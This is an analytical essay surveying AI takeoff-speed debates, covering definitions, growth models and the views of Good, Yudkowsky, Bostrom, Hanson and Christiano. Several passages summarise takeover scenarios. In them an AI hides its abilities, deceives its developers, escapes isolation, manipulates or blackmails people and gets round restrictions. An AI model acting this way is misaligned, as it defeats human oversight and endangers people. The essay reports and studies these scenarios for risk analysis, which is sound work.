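# Takeoff speed and deployment assumptions in AI risk scenarios

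## What do AI risk scenarios assume about speed and deployment?

An AI risk scenario is an account of how advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Some scenarios are a few paragraphs of argument, while others are dated narratives. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes one possible future period by period, with numbers, and has two endings, one in which developers keep racing and one in which they slow down. A scenario can be useful even if it is unlikely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, compares forecasts of advanced AI to the contingencies that defence planners prepare for without first agreeing how likely they are.

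AI risk scenarios depend heavily on four assumptions, whether or not the author states them. The first is how fast AI capabilities grow. The second is whether the developer keeps the system in-house, sells access to millions of customers or lets anyone download it. The third is network access, meaning whether the system can reach the internet and so other people's computers. The fourth is autonomous operation, meaning how much the system does without a human directing or checking it.

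Assumptions about speed and deployment depend on each other. If a system gains its abilities within days inside one laboratory, nobody outside has seen a weaker version misbehave, and the danger depends heavily on whether the system has an internet connection. If thousands of firms have used its weaker predecessors for years, online and with little supervision, the danger can come from ordinary use, without any system having to escape.

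### AGI, superintelligence and takeoff

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do about all the intellectual work people do, but definitions differ in how much they require. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) requires AGI to readily perform every cognitive task as well as a human professional. Sarma and colleagues require only that it can do most economically valuable work. The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to use.

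Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes economic, scientific and military ability in its definition. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom set a higher threshold for "strong" superintelligence, which vastly exceeds the combined intellect of present-day humanity.

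Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability, or small influence on the world, to far more. Davidson distinguishes capability takeoff, which is growth in what AI systems can do, from impact takeoff, which is growth in what they change in the world. A model that could do an accountant's job counts towards capability takeoff as soon as it exists, but towards impact takeoff only once firms put it to work.

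Davidson guessed in 2023 that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of all cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them, and about ten years to go from actually doing 20% of those tasks in the economy to doing more than 95%. Deployment would take longer because new technologies spread slowly, workers and organisations that stand to lose would resist, and people would hesitate to hand over important decisions even to AI they have reason to trust. This reasoning assumes that AI does what people want. Misaligned AI, whose aims differ from those its developers intended, could override human decisions about where to use it, and its impact would then jump. A scenario with a long gap between capability and impact therefore assumes that people restrict AI systems or take years to adopt them, and that the systems don't override those decisions.

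The speed of AI progress also matters, whatever level of capability AI eventually reaches. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that the costs of adjusting to a technology plausibly rise with the pace of change, as some economists think happened when a surge of Chinese imports hit labour markets in other countries. It also argues that regulators, legal systems and democratic procedures may not keep up.

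### Four measures of speed

Bostrom measured takeoff speed by how long a machine takes to go from roughly human level to strong superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Barnett (2020) explains in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* that Bostrom tied these categories to what people could do in response. In a slow takeoff, governments can react and developers can test stronger systems step by step, but in a fast one people can do almost nothing, and the outcome depends on whichever project got there. AI already beats people at some tasks and trails them at others, so no particular day marks when it reaches human level. For that reason, Tobias Baumann, whose proposal Barnett includes, preferred to track the share of world economic activity that comes from autonomous AI systems.

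In 2018, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined a takeoff as slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and as fast otherwise. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) reproduces this definition. Output that grows by a fraction *g* each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, so a doubling in *T* years needs yearly growth of 2^(1/*T*) − 1.

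| Time for output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| About 23 years | 3%, roughly the recent world rate |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Suppose annual growth rises from 3% to 8%, 15%, 25%, 35% and then 100% in successive years. In the four years before growth reaches 100%, output multiplies by 1.08 × 1.15 × 1.25 × 1.35, or about 2.1. The takeoff is slow because output doubles over four years before it doubles in one, even though the economy takes only five years to go from normal growth to doubling every year. If growth had jumped straight from 3% to 100%, output would have grown by less than 13% in the four years before the jump, and the takeoff would be fast.

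AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, searched the historical record for growth that would count as fast when the definition is scaled up to longer periods. To qualify, world output had to double in some number of years without an earlier doubling over a period four times as long. The project found one clear case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of agriculture, a period from which few data survive. The Industrial Revolution does not qualify. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would thus have almost no precedent, which is some reason to doubt it, though not a strong one if AI differs in kind from earlier technology. Barnett also describes a third possibility, "no takeoff", in which world output never doubles in a single year.

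Davidson measures takeoff as the time from AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do 100%. Slow adoption does not distort this measure, because it concerns what AI could do, but the choice of starting point does. Davidson gave a 25% chance that this takeoff would last less than a year. The chance fell to 10% when the measure covered only tasks in AI research and development. Davidson expected AI to automate its own field early, so much of the acceleration would already be under way by the time AI could do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks.

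The newest of the four measures comes from Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*. It is the number of years of progress that physical technology, in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft, would make in each calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in those fields in 2028. A year of progress means the average amount that human scientists and engineers have advanced these fields per year over the past 20 years or so.

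Cotra describes three views of how quickly AI could transform the world. On the fast view, AI that fully automates AI research sets off a feedback loop in software alone, which within months produces AI far beyond human ability. Physical technology barely changes during this period, but then technologies that would have taken people centuries, such as molecular nanotechnology or whole-brain emulation, arrive in months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, a similar loop exists but cannot run on software alone. AI and robots must also take over the whole chain of physical production on which AI depends, so progress builds more gradually and its physical signs appear before a fully automated scientist does. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years. On the third view, there is no takeoff, and automated science makes research modestly faster or merely keeps it from stagnating. Cotra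 suspects that most people who doubt the extreme risks of AI hold this third view.

The faster technology advances, the more a lead in AI matters. If technology advances ten years per calendar year, a country six months ahead in AI is five years ahead in weapons. At 400 years per calendar year, it is two centuries ahead and probably holds a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. But measuring physical progress this way would miss a software-only explosion, the case that worries people most, because physical technology would still advance about one year per calendar year while AI went from human level to far above it.

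### Slow on one measure, fast on another

Years before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, described a scenario in which different measures of takeoff speed give different results. A government joins with a leading technology company, requisitions the country's major computing centres and builds a human-level AGI. The system works under restrictions and costs $10,000 per hour of subjective thought, so few businesses could afford it. But it is good at predicting human behaviour, and it helps convince officials that the safeguards are sufficient, despite objections from people calling for more. Humanity soon passes what Kokotajlo calls the point of no return, after which people can do little to reduce the risk. Economic growth speeds up gradually, as costs fall and the system gets round its restrictions, and output doubles over four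 years before it first doubles within a single year.

That takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition but fast for anyone relying on warning signs. The difference comes from deployment, because a single project controls the system and it is too expensive for ordinary work. Kokotajlo also describes the reverse case, in which AI products take years to spread. Economic growth stays near 3% while warnings accumulate, many projects compete and everyone is alarmed, and then it jumps to 300% without a period at 30% in between. This takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition, even though people have had every chance to prepare.

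Kokotajlo would define a slower takeoff by the conditions leading up to the point of no return: people can learn from small failures, AI systems are diverse, alarm is widespread, progress is spread over many projects, and the world has already become strange. Kokotajlo concedes that this definition lacks precise criteria. It comes closer to the reason for caring about speed, but whether its conditions hold is much easier to dispute than a growth rate.

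The label "slow" has itself caused confusion, because the takeoff Christiano had in mind would be fast by everyday standards. Kokotajlo quotes Christiano comparing it to the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. If that revolution took 150 years, the takeoff would take between 18 months and 15 years. Arnold (2024), in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, warned that policymakers would think the term meant they had extra time. A smooth takeoff might well finish sooner than a sharp one, because weaker AI systems would help build stronger ones throughout, whereas in a sharp takeoff AI would contribute little to its own development until near the end.

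Arnold proposed "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard". Several people replied that these terms also had problems. One noted that a smooth takeoff can still be very short, so the new terms don't indicate length. Another thought any pair of words was too coarse, since "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another. That person recommended naming a start and an end and giving a number. A third objected that "soft", "smooth" and "gradual" all suggest that ordinary people will have time to orient themselves.

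Takeoff speed is best described with numbers where an author supplies them. As shorthand, "sudden" and "gradual" are less misleading than "fast" and "slow", provided readers keep the definitions in mind. A sudden takeoff takes days to months and gives little visible warning; the literature also calls it fast takeoff, hard takeoff or "FOOM". In a gradual takeoff, slightly weaker systems visibly change the world before more powerful ones arrive, though this may still leave only a year or two of warning.

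### Continuity, concentration and dates

Continuous progress can be very quick. Alexander (2023), in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is close in height to the points a millimetre away. Davidson gave about a 15% chance to a takeoff of under a year, even with no sudden kinks in the trend. A discontinuity is a jump in a measured trend equal to many years of earlier progress. Whether a jump has occurred depends on which trend one extends. Barnett observes that someone who extrapolated from the eighteenth century would have got the nineteenth badly wrong.

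Speed also differs from concentration, which is whether one project pulls far ahead of everyone else. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that machine intelligence could make the economy double within months, yet he expects no single project to outstrip the rest of the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI described a takeoff that is both quick and local, in which one system outgrows the world's ability to control it. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a wiki page that sorts five positions by such features, attributes to Kokotajlo scenarios in which one project gains a decisive advantage without any discontinuity. The page calls that combination unstable, because a project with such an advantage could probably produce a discontinuity soon afterwards.

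When takeoff starts is a separate question from how long it lasts. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. It defines this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below one half, and listed several other events a forecast might refer to, from AI's first large physical effects to the point of no return. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that it would take 1.5 years at full speed to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts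 at virtually all cognitive tasks.

AGI's arrival date and the speed of takeoff influence each other. Davidson found that if AGI takes much less computing power to train than the central estimate, it arrives earlier and the takeoff is shorter, with the chance of a takeoff under a year rising from 25% to 40%. Yet people often combine early arrival dates with long takeoffs. Cotra thinks this explains why many who expect AGI within a few years are not especially worried about it. The pattern arises partly because people define AGI differently. Those with the shortest forecasts tend to have a less capable system in mind, which makes the time from AGI to superintelligence look longer.

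## Why did early accounts expect a sudden takeoff?

Early writers expected a sudden takeoff because AI research is intellectual work. A machine good enough at that work could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. They developed this argument between 1965 and 2014 with few capable AI systems to observe, so they reasoned from evolution, nuclear physics and simple growth equations.

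### The ultraintelligent machine

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its best-known early form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good also wrote that human survival depends on building the machine early.

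Good's argument has a gap, because a machine that can design a better one might design one that is only slightly better. Suppose the first improvement adds 10 points of ability on some scale, and each improvement makes possible another half as large. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and they never add up to more than 20. An explosion requires each gain to lead to another about as large. The philosopher David Chalmers named this requirement the proportionality thesis, and *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats it as the central open question. Good's argument also contains no timescale, so a round of improvement could take an hour or a decade.

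In *The coming technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, largely because computer hardware had improved so steadily. He argued that once such intelligence drives progress, it will create still more intelligent entities on ever shorter timescales. His only support for this acceleration was a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt and sometimes invent, but often no faster than natural selection does. People are far quicker because they can model the world and test ideas in their heads, and minds beyond ours might bring a similar speed-up.

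### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

Yudkowsky recast the argument as one about a threshold. The main early statement of this version is "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). People accumulate knowledge, but their brains have hardly changed in 10,000 years. Evolution accumulates adaptations, but mutation and selection work in much the same way throughout. An AI that could rewrite its own code would improve its own ability to make further improvements.

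In 2008, Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor to answer the obvious objection that AI research had always been slow. Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium into a pile. The behaviour of such a pile depends on *k*, the average number of fissions caused by the neutrons from one fission. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. The team pulled out the last control rod in steps, and each time the radiation rose and then levelled off. After one more pull of twelve inches, *k* reached 1.0006, and the radiation doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the pile down.

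The radiation doubled only every two minutes because a few neutrons emerge about ten seconds late, which stretches the average generation to a tenth of a second. Two minutes therefore contain 1,200 generations, and 1.0006 to the power of 1,200 is about 2. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge almost immediately, had given the same *k* on their own, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second.

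In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky draws two lessons from Fermi's reactor. The first is that the speed of research on a process is not evidence of how fast the process will run. The second is that steady progress can produce an abrupt change, because an improvement that triggers 0.9994 further improvements on average behaves quite differently from one that triggers 1.0006. Both points are sound, but they don't establish whether AI has such a threshold or where it would be. Fermi had calculated in advance that the pile would become critical between layers 56 and 57, but nobody had a comparable theory of intelligence. Yudkowsky acknowledged this in 2013, and also denied that he had meant the reactor as an argument by analogy.

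The 2013 report describes three possibilities, according to how much further ability an AI gets by investing its ability in itself:

- In the "fizzle", *k* is below 1. Performance rises only with the logarithm of the work put in, so an AI that puts in a million units of work gets back 6 (using logarithms to base 10). Reinvesting those 6 units changes the result by less than a hundred-thousandth.
- In the "combustion", *k* is slightly above 1. AI gradually takes over more of the economy's intellectual work and growth speeds up, but any single AI contributes little compared with the rest of the world. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it.
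- In the "explosion", *k* is well above 1 and the AI can reinvest quickly, by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing computing power. It needs no new chip factories until it is already far beyond human ability.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for the explosion was human evolution. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, with about six times as much prefrontal cortex, yet only humans built skyscrapers. Natural selection had pushed fairly steadily throughout. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which one might have expected if each step in intelligence were much harder than the last. *New report*, Yudkowsky's summary of the report, adds that the growth of hominid brains is evidence that extra brain tissue was becoming more worthwhile, presumably because its wiring had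 improved.

This is some evidence against the fizzle, but it is hard to infer a takeoff speed from it. Natural selection doesn't aim at intelligence, and selection pressure for intelligence may have risen as social life became more complicated. A participant in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading-group discussion of Bostrom's 2014 book, raised this problem about similar evolutionary arguments. Yudkowsky called the comparison of intervals "incredibly oversimplified".

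The 2008 chapter also gives reasons for assuming large jumps. Yudkowsky thought they were probable, but he also gave two reasons that don't bear on how likely they are. He considered the assumption cautious, and he thought it would discourage people from building AI they did not understand.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom put the argument into one expression:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

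Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, whoever supplies it. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given improvement takes. In Bostrom's expression, intelligence (*I*) grows at a rate equal to optimization power (*O*) divided by recalcitrance (*R*), or d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*. Bostrom called the expression merely qualitative until someone says how to measure the three quantities. It is still useful for seeing which assumptions produce which kind of growth.

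If a human team supplies constant effort and difficulty stays constant, intelligence grows linearly. If the AI does all the work, its effort equals its intelligence, and difficulty stays constant, then d*I*/d*t* is proportional to *I* and growth is exponential. If difficulty, *R*, also falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, so that *R* = 1/*I*, then d*I*/d*t* = *I*². Starting from *I* = 1, the solution is *I* = 1/(1 − *t*), so each doubling takes half as long as the one before and intelligence becomes infinite at *t* = 1.

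| Assumption | Equation | Time to reach 2 | Time to reach 4 | Time to reach 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant effort, constant difficulty | d*I*/d*t* = 1 | 1 year | 3 years | 7 years |
| Effort equals intelligence, constant difficulty | d*I*/d*t* = *I* | 0.69 years | 1.39 years | 2.08 years |
| Effort equals intelligence, falling difficulty | d*I*/d*t* = *I*² | 0.5 years | 0.75 years | 0.875 years |

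No real system becomes infinitely intelligent. The third line describes what happens until the system nears physical limits or the easy improvements run out.

In Bostrom's own example, people keep helping to improve the AI. Before the AI contributes much, constant human effort doubles its capacity every 18 months, which implies that further improvement is already getting easier as capacity rises. Eventually the AI supplies as much effort as everyone else working on it, a point Bostrom called the crossover. If difficulty keeps falling in the same way, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capacity grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months of the crossover and, in the equation, becomes infinite at 18 months.

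The same equation can also produce much slower growth. Suppose the AI still does all the work, but recalcitrance, the difficulty of making further improvements, rises in proportion to intelligence. Doubling the AI's intelligence then doubles both effort and recalcitrance, so intelligence grows linearly. If recalcitrance rises more slowly than intelligence, growth is faster than linear, but each doubling takes longer than the last. A feedback loop is therefore not enough to cause an explosion, and the outcome depends mostly on how recalcitrance changes as intelligence increases. Researchers now try to estimate this relationship using growth models and data on AI research.

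Bostrom recognised that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, might rise, but he still thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. Exponential growth can be very quick if the doubling time is short, and Bostrom suggested, without an estimate to support it, that software improving at electronic speed might double its ability in seconds.

### Overhangs

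One reason early accounts gave for expecting low recalcitrance just when AI reaches human level was that resources might already be available but unused. A hardware overhang exists if, when someone first writes human-level software, there is already enough computing power to run vast numbers of copies at great speed. The jump in capability would then require only money to rent more machines, not scientific progress. Bostrom estimated that if the first such program ran on a personal computer, a million dollars would multiply its computing power by thousands. Yudkowsky had imagined a promising demonstration attracting $100 million, enough to buy a thousand times more computing power, though he doubted that this would yield anything close to a thousand times the intelligence.

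Bostrom also described a content overhang, in which a system can quickly become more capable by reading material that already exists. In his example, a system reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at the speed of software that was then processing 500 million web pages. It thinks fast but knows little, so overall it is about as capable as a person. Within weeks it has absorbed the Library of Congress and is far above human level.

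Missing insights could have a similar effect. If programmers had everything but one key idea, finding it might take AI from below human level to far above it. A jump could also be partly an illusion. The difference between a dull person and Einstein looks enormous to us, but it is tiny on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees. AI might therefore look stupid for decades and then cross the whole human range in a month. Yudkowsky proposed this picture but did not find it plausible in exactly that form, because it assumes that AI advances at a slow, steady pace throughout.

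Readers in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion found the overhangs unconvincing. A project would presumably use cheap hardware and freely available text as soon as they helped, before reaching human level. A system that reads so fast would probably have read most of the internet while it was still learning to read. Overhangs are also one-off gains, which cannot drive continuing growth, and late discoveries that suddenly make a large project work seem rare in any field. Another reader replied that weaker systems might be unable to use these resources at all, so the ability to use them would arrive in one step, but admitted that this step would then need an explanation.

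The sceptics have been largely right about content. Developers train language models on an enormous amount of text from the web, and were doing so long before the models could do a professional's job. The case of hardware is less clear. Companies already spend so much on computers for training that a thousandfold expansion would no longer be cheap. But a hardware overhang still exists in one sense. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so a company that has just finished training can run a great many copies on the same machines.

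### Why one project might win

If a takeoff is quick, whoever starts first may finish before anyone else begins. Bostrom compared possible takeoff speeds with the gaps between the United States and the Soviet Union in six twentieth-century technology races. These gaps ranged from one month, for the first human spaceflight, to 60 months, for missiles carrying several independently targeted warheads. The Soviet atomic bomb came 49 months after the American one. A takeoff of hours, days or weeks would be shorter than nearly all such gaps, so two projects would be very unlikely to go through it at the same time. If takeoff lasted decades, several projects would be going through it at once.

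A takeoff of intermediate length could still have one winner. In Bostrom's example, takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. If the leader starts six months before its rival, their takeoffs overlap, but the leader finishes three months before the rival reaches the crossover. The leader would then have a decisive strategic advantage and could use it to shut the rival down.

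The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to conquer the world, but Bostrom thought an AI might be less restrained. People dislike gambling everything they have, whereas an AI could have goals that make such a gamble worthwhile. A single unified AI also would not have to worry about betrayal by co-conspirators, as humans do. With a large enough technological lead, taking over might also be far less destructive than a nuclear war.

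Yudkowsky had reached a similar conclusion in his 2008 chapter through what he calls the first-mover effect. One AI might solve protein folding three days before another and build working nanotechnology six hours before it, and that lead would be enough to disable the second AI. Another might seize the internet's spare computing power and keep it from its rivals. A very small lead is decisive in these examples because the technology the leading AI obtains is so powerful. The examples therefore depend on how much a superintelligence could do in the physical world in a few hours, as well as on how quickly an AI could become superintelligent.

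### Two takeover scenarios

Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario begins with an AI that thinks a million times faster than a human brain, so that a year of thought takes 31 seconds. Human helpers would be unbearably slow for it, so it looks for the shortest route to fast tools of its own. It works out protein folding well enough to design proteins for particular jobs. It emails the corresponding DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which offered delivery within 72 hours, and finds one person it can pay, blackmail or fool into mixing the vials that arrive. The proteins assemble into a crude molecular machine that takes instructions, perhaps as sound waves sent through the beaker by a speaker. That machine builds better ones, until the AI has molecular nanotechnology and can rearrange matter on a large scale.

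Yudkowsky guessed that all this might take about a week, or 19,500 years of thinking time for the AI. The details were only an illustration, since a superior mind would probably find a better plan. One of them has since partly come true, though unexpectedly through a specialised program. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which scientists everywhere use, largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020. Designing proteins that assemble into a general-purpose factory is a much harder problem.

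Bostrom's 2014 scenario has four phases. In the first, researchers build a "seed AI", a system that can improve itself but still relies on programmers for most of the work. In the second, it becomes better than the programmers at designing AI, and an intelligence explosion takes it to superintelligence. It acquires whatever skills it lacked, including strategy, hacking and persuasion. In the third, it prepares in secret, hiding its abilities and pretending to be cooperative. If its developers have confined it to an isolated computer, it talks them into connecting it or breaks out through a security flaw. It then gathers money, computers and human collaborators, or takes control of automated laboratories. In the fourth, it no longer needs secrecy. It might strike with weapons it has already spread around the world, or build over the planet's surface and destroy the conditions people need to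 live.

| Assumption | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Bostrom, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has such a system | One AI acts, with no rival in the story | One superintelligence exists and has no peers |
| Use before the takeoff | No customers or earlier products appear | The seed AI is a research system without customers |
| Network access | The AI can send email from the start | The AI may start in isolation and then get out |
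| Human direction | None | Programmers do most of the work at first, then lose control |

In Bostrom's story, the secrecy comes mainly from the AI, which deceives its own developers. But his argument also allows for a secret project. In 2014 he saw no sign that intelligence agencies were looking hard for promising AI projects, and he did not rule out that a small team or even a lone hacker could make the final breakthrough. He thought that governments that saw an intelligence explosion coming, though, would probably try to take over the project.

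These scenarios depend more on the AI's lack of earlier use than on its isolation. Without earlier use, nobody outside the project has seen a weaker version misbehave, and defenders have no comparable AI of their own. Isolation matters less because, as Bostrom noted, a superintelligence without a connection would need only a few extra steps, since it could probably persuade or outwit the people guarding it. In both scenarios, humanity does not recover from its first serious encounter with such an AI.

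### Hanson's objections

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question on a blog, and MIRI later collected the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson began by imagining UberTool, a company that makes tools that help to make better tools. It keeps the best ones for itself and plans to continue in private until it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance, since tools have always improved one another but these bursts of improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history had been strong and lasting enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy.

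The engineer Douglas Engelbart led a real candidate for such a takeoff. He saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he spent years leading a skilled team that tried to do this. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software in advance would have helped Engelbart much. Good tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

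Hanson then listed what determines how far the best competitor pulls ahead. The lead is larger when winning once makes it easier to win again, or when success depends on a few crucial choices. It is smaller when information leaks, when competitors share standards and when they buy parts from one another. The first forms of life seem to have eliminated every alternative, whereas farming and industry spread much more evenly. Hanson attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily, and thought it was a good sign for the next transition.

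Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it, most importantly "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further progress. He thought this and the advantage of having won before explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. A computer mouse may help an engineer work, but it doesn't improve the engineer's brain. Yudkowsky later made the same point about all of history, arguing that agriculture, science and computers paid off well even though nobody could reinvest the gains in bigger or faster brains, whereas an AI could. Hanson did not see why AI systems would accumulate advantages any faster than human teams with good tools.

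Yudkowsky disputed the claim that progress needs thousands of small contributions. He argued that a single insight can make a whole class of problems easier, as the idea of a chain reaction did for nuclear energy. In his 2008 chapter, he asked readers to imagine a world in which small amounts of enriched uranium already powered cars and ships before anyone had thought of the chain reaction. He thought computers were in a similar position, because the materials for dangerous AI were everywhere and only the knowledge was missing.

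Each side relied heavily on a few cases. Engelbart's team did not pull far ahead of the rest of the world with its better tools, but humans still did all the inventing. Humans left their evolutionary relatives far behind, but chimpanzees had no way to copy a human brain. A rival AI company can hire researchers, read papers, steal files or simply learn that something is possible. This keeps it close only if copying takes less time than the takeoff. Leaks that spread over months would make little difference in a takeoff that lasts a week, so Hanson's objection to a single winner is much stronger for a long takeoff than for a very short one.

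Hanson's account of how AI would be built has proved more accurate. Modern systems rest on many published ideas, shared software and specialised chips from outside suppliers, and several companies have developed them in parallel. But people did most of the research during this period, so this record cannot settle what happens once AI does it.

### Which premises belonged to their time?

Several premises of the early accounts dated from before large neural networks dominated AI. Yudkowsky and Bostrom often pictured an AI that could inspect and rewrite its own code. Most of a modern system's ability lies in billions of numerical parameters set by training, which neither people nor AI systems can edit the way a programmer edits code. An AI can still improve its successors by writing training software, generating data and designing experiments, but a large improvement usually requires another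 training run, which takes time and a lot of computing power. This makes a week-long intelligence explosion harder to picture, though one might still be possible if better software could raise ability without much new training.

The assumption that advanced AI would come from a small, obscure project is also outdated. Yudkowsky thought it "extremely questionable" that AI needed large computers, and he thought understanding mattered more. Researchers have since made AI far more capable by using enormous computers, while still understanding its inner workings poorly. Such projects are expensive and conspicuous, and their developers earn money from earlier models while building new ones. Yudkowsky did anticipate part of this in his 2008 chapter, where he warned that cheaper computing would let people build AI with less understanding of it and would do nothing to make it safe.

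Other premises do not depend on any particular kind of AI. Software can run faster than a brain, and anyone with enough hardware can copy it. If AI can do AI research, improvements in AI speed up that research, and if this feedback is strong enough, a small lead can become very large. A misaligned system that understands its situation also has reason to hide its aims. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 scenario keeps these premises but starts from a trained neural network.

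Yudkowsky also argued for preparing for a sudden takeoff even without being sure of it, because an AI that stays safe through a sudden jump should also stay safe through slow growth. This is a reasonable standard for designing one AI, but it covers less of the danger if progress is gradual, because many developers will then build AI systems and some of those systems will not meet the standard. Yudkowsky allowed for this in 2008, writing that without sharp jumps people could switch to making most AI systems safe and relying on them to protect humanity from the rest.

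## Why did others expect a gradual takeoff?

People who expect a gradual takeoff mostly accept that AI could eventually improve itself very quickly, but they think companies will build and sell somewhat weaker systems first, and that those systems will already have changed the world by then. Hanson had argued for gradual change since 2008, but later writers mostly discuss Christiano's version of the argument, from his essay "Takeoff speeds" (2018). Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the essay in September 2021, first through Yudkowsky's section-by-section comments and then in a long text conversation.

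### Christiano's argument

Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse. That AI would still be extremely useful and would raise economic growth and military strength almost as much, so developers would have every reason to build it as soon as they could. If it is worth raising some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half that sum to train one that could transform the world, and to collect six months of enormous profits. On this view, by the time the most powerful system arrives, competitors will have been using its predecessors for years. Growth will climb to perhaps 50% a year before it reaches 100%, so world output will double over about four years before it first doubles in one.

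Christiano described gradual takeoff as the view that AI will matter sooner, because weaker systems would have large effects before superintelligence exists. Yudkowsky thought this description was misleading. The large effects come sooner relative to superintelligence, but people who expect a gradual takeoff usually expect those effects at a later date than people who expect a fast one.

Christiano was not confident that takeoff would be gradual. In 2018 he gave a sudden takeoff, by the doubling definition, about a 30% chance. In a later comment on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, he raised this to 40–50%. Nearly all of that probability was for scenarios close to the boundary between sudden and gradual takeoff, and he gave less than 10% to AI leaping ahead more or less out of nowhere.

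The post Christiano was answering points out that AI's share of the economy could stay too small to notice until just before AI takes over most production. He replied with a simple model in which AI can replace people perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year.

| Year | AI output as a share of human output | Total output (human output = 1) | Growth in the past year |
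|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.01 | |
| 1 | 4% | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 11% | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 33% | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 100% | 2.00 | 50% |
| 5 | 300% | 4.00 | 100% |

Output almost doubles in the four years before the one-year doubling, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling, so the takeoff barely counts as gradual. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced an eighth as much as people. Total output would have risen by only about an eighth in the previous four years, so the takeoff would be sudden.

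Christiano thought AI output was already growing faster than threefold a year, so on this model alone he should have expected a sudden takeoff. He expected a slower one because people and AI produce more together than they would separately, new computers take time to build, and investment can't keep multiplying. But if most AI systems work on AI research, progress could speed up when they match millions of human workers, long before they match billions. He thought the biggest question was how much revenue AI would earn before it transformed the economy. Tens of trillions of dollars would make a gradual takeoff very likely, while tens or hundreds of billions would leave its speed uncertain.

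### Chimpanzees and humans

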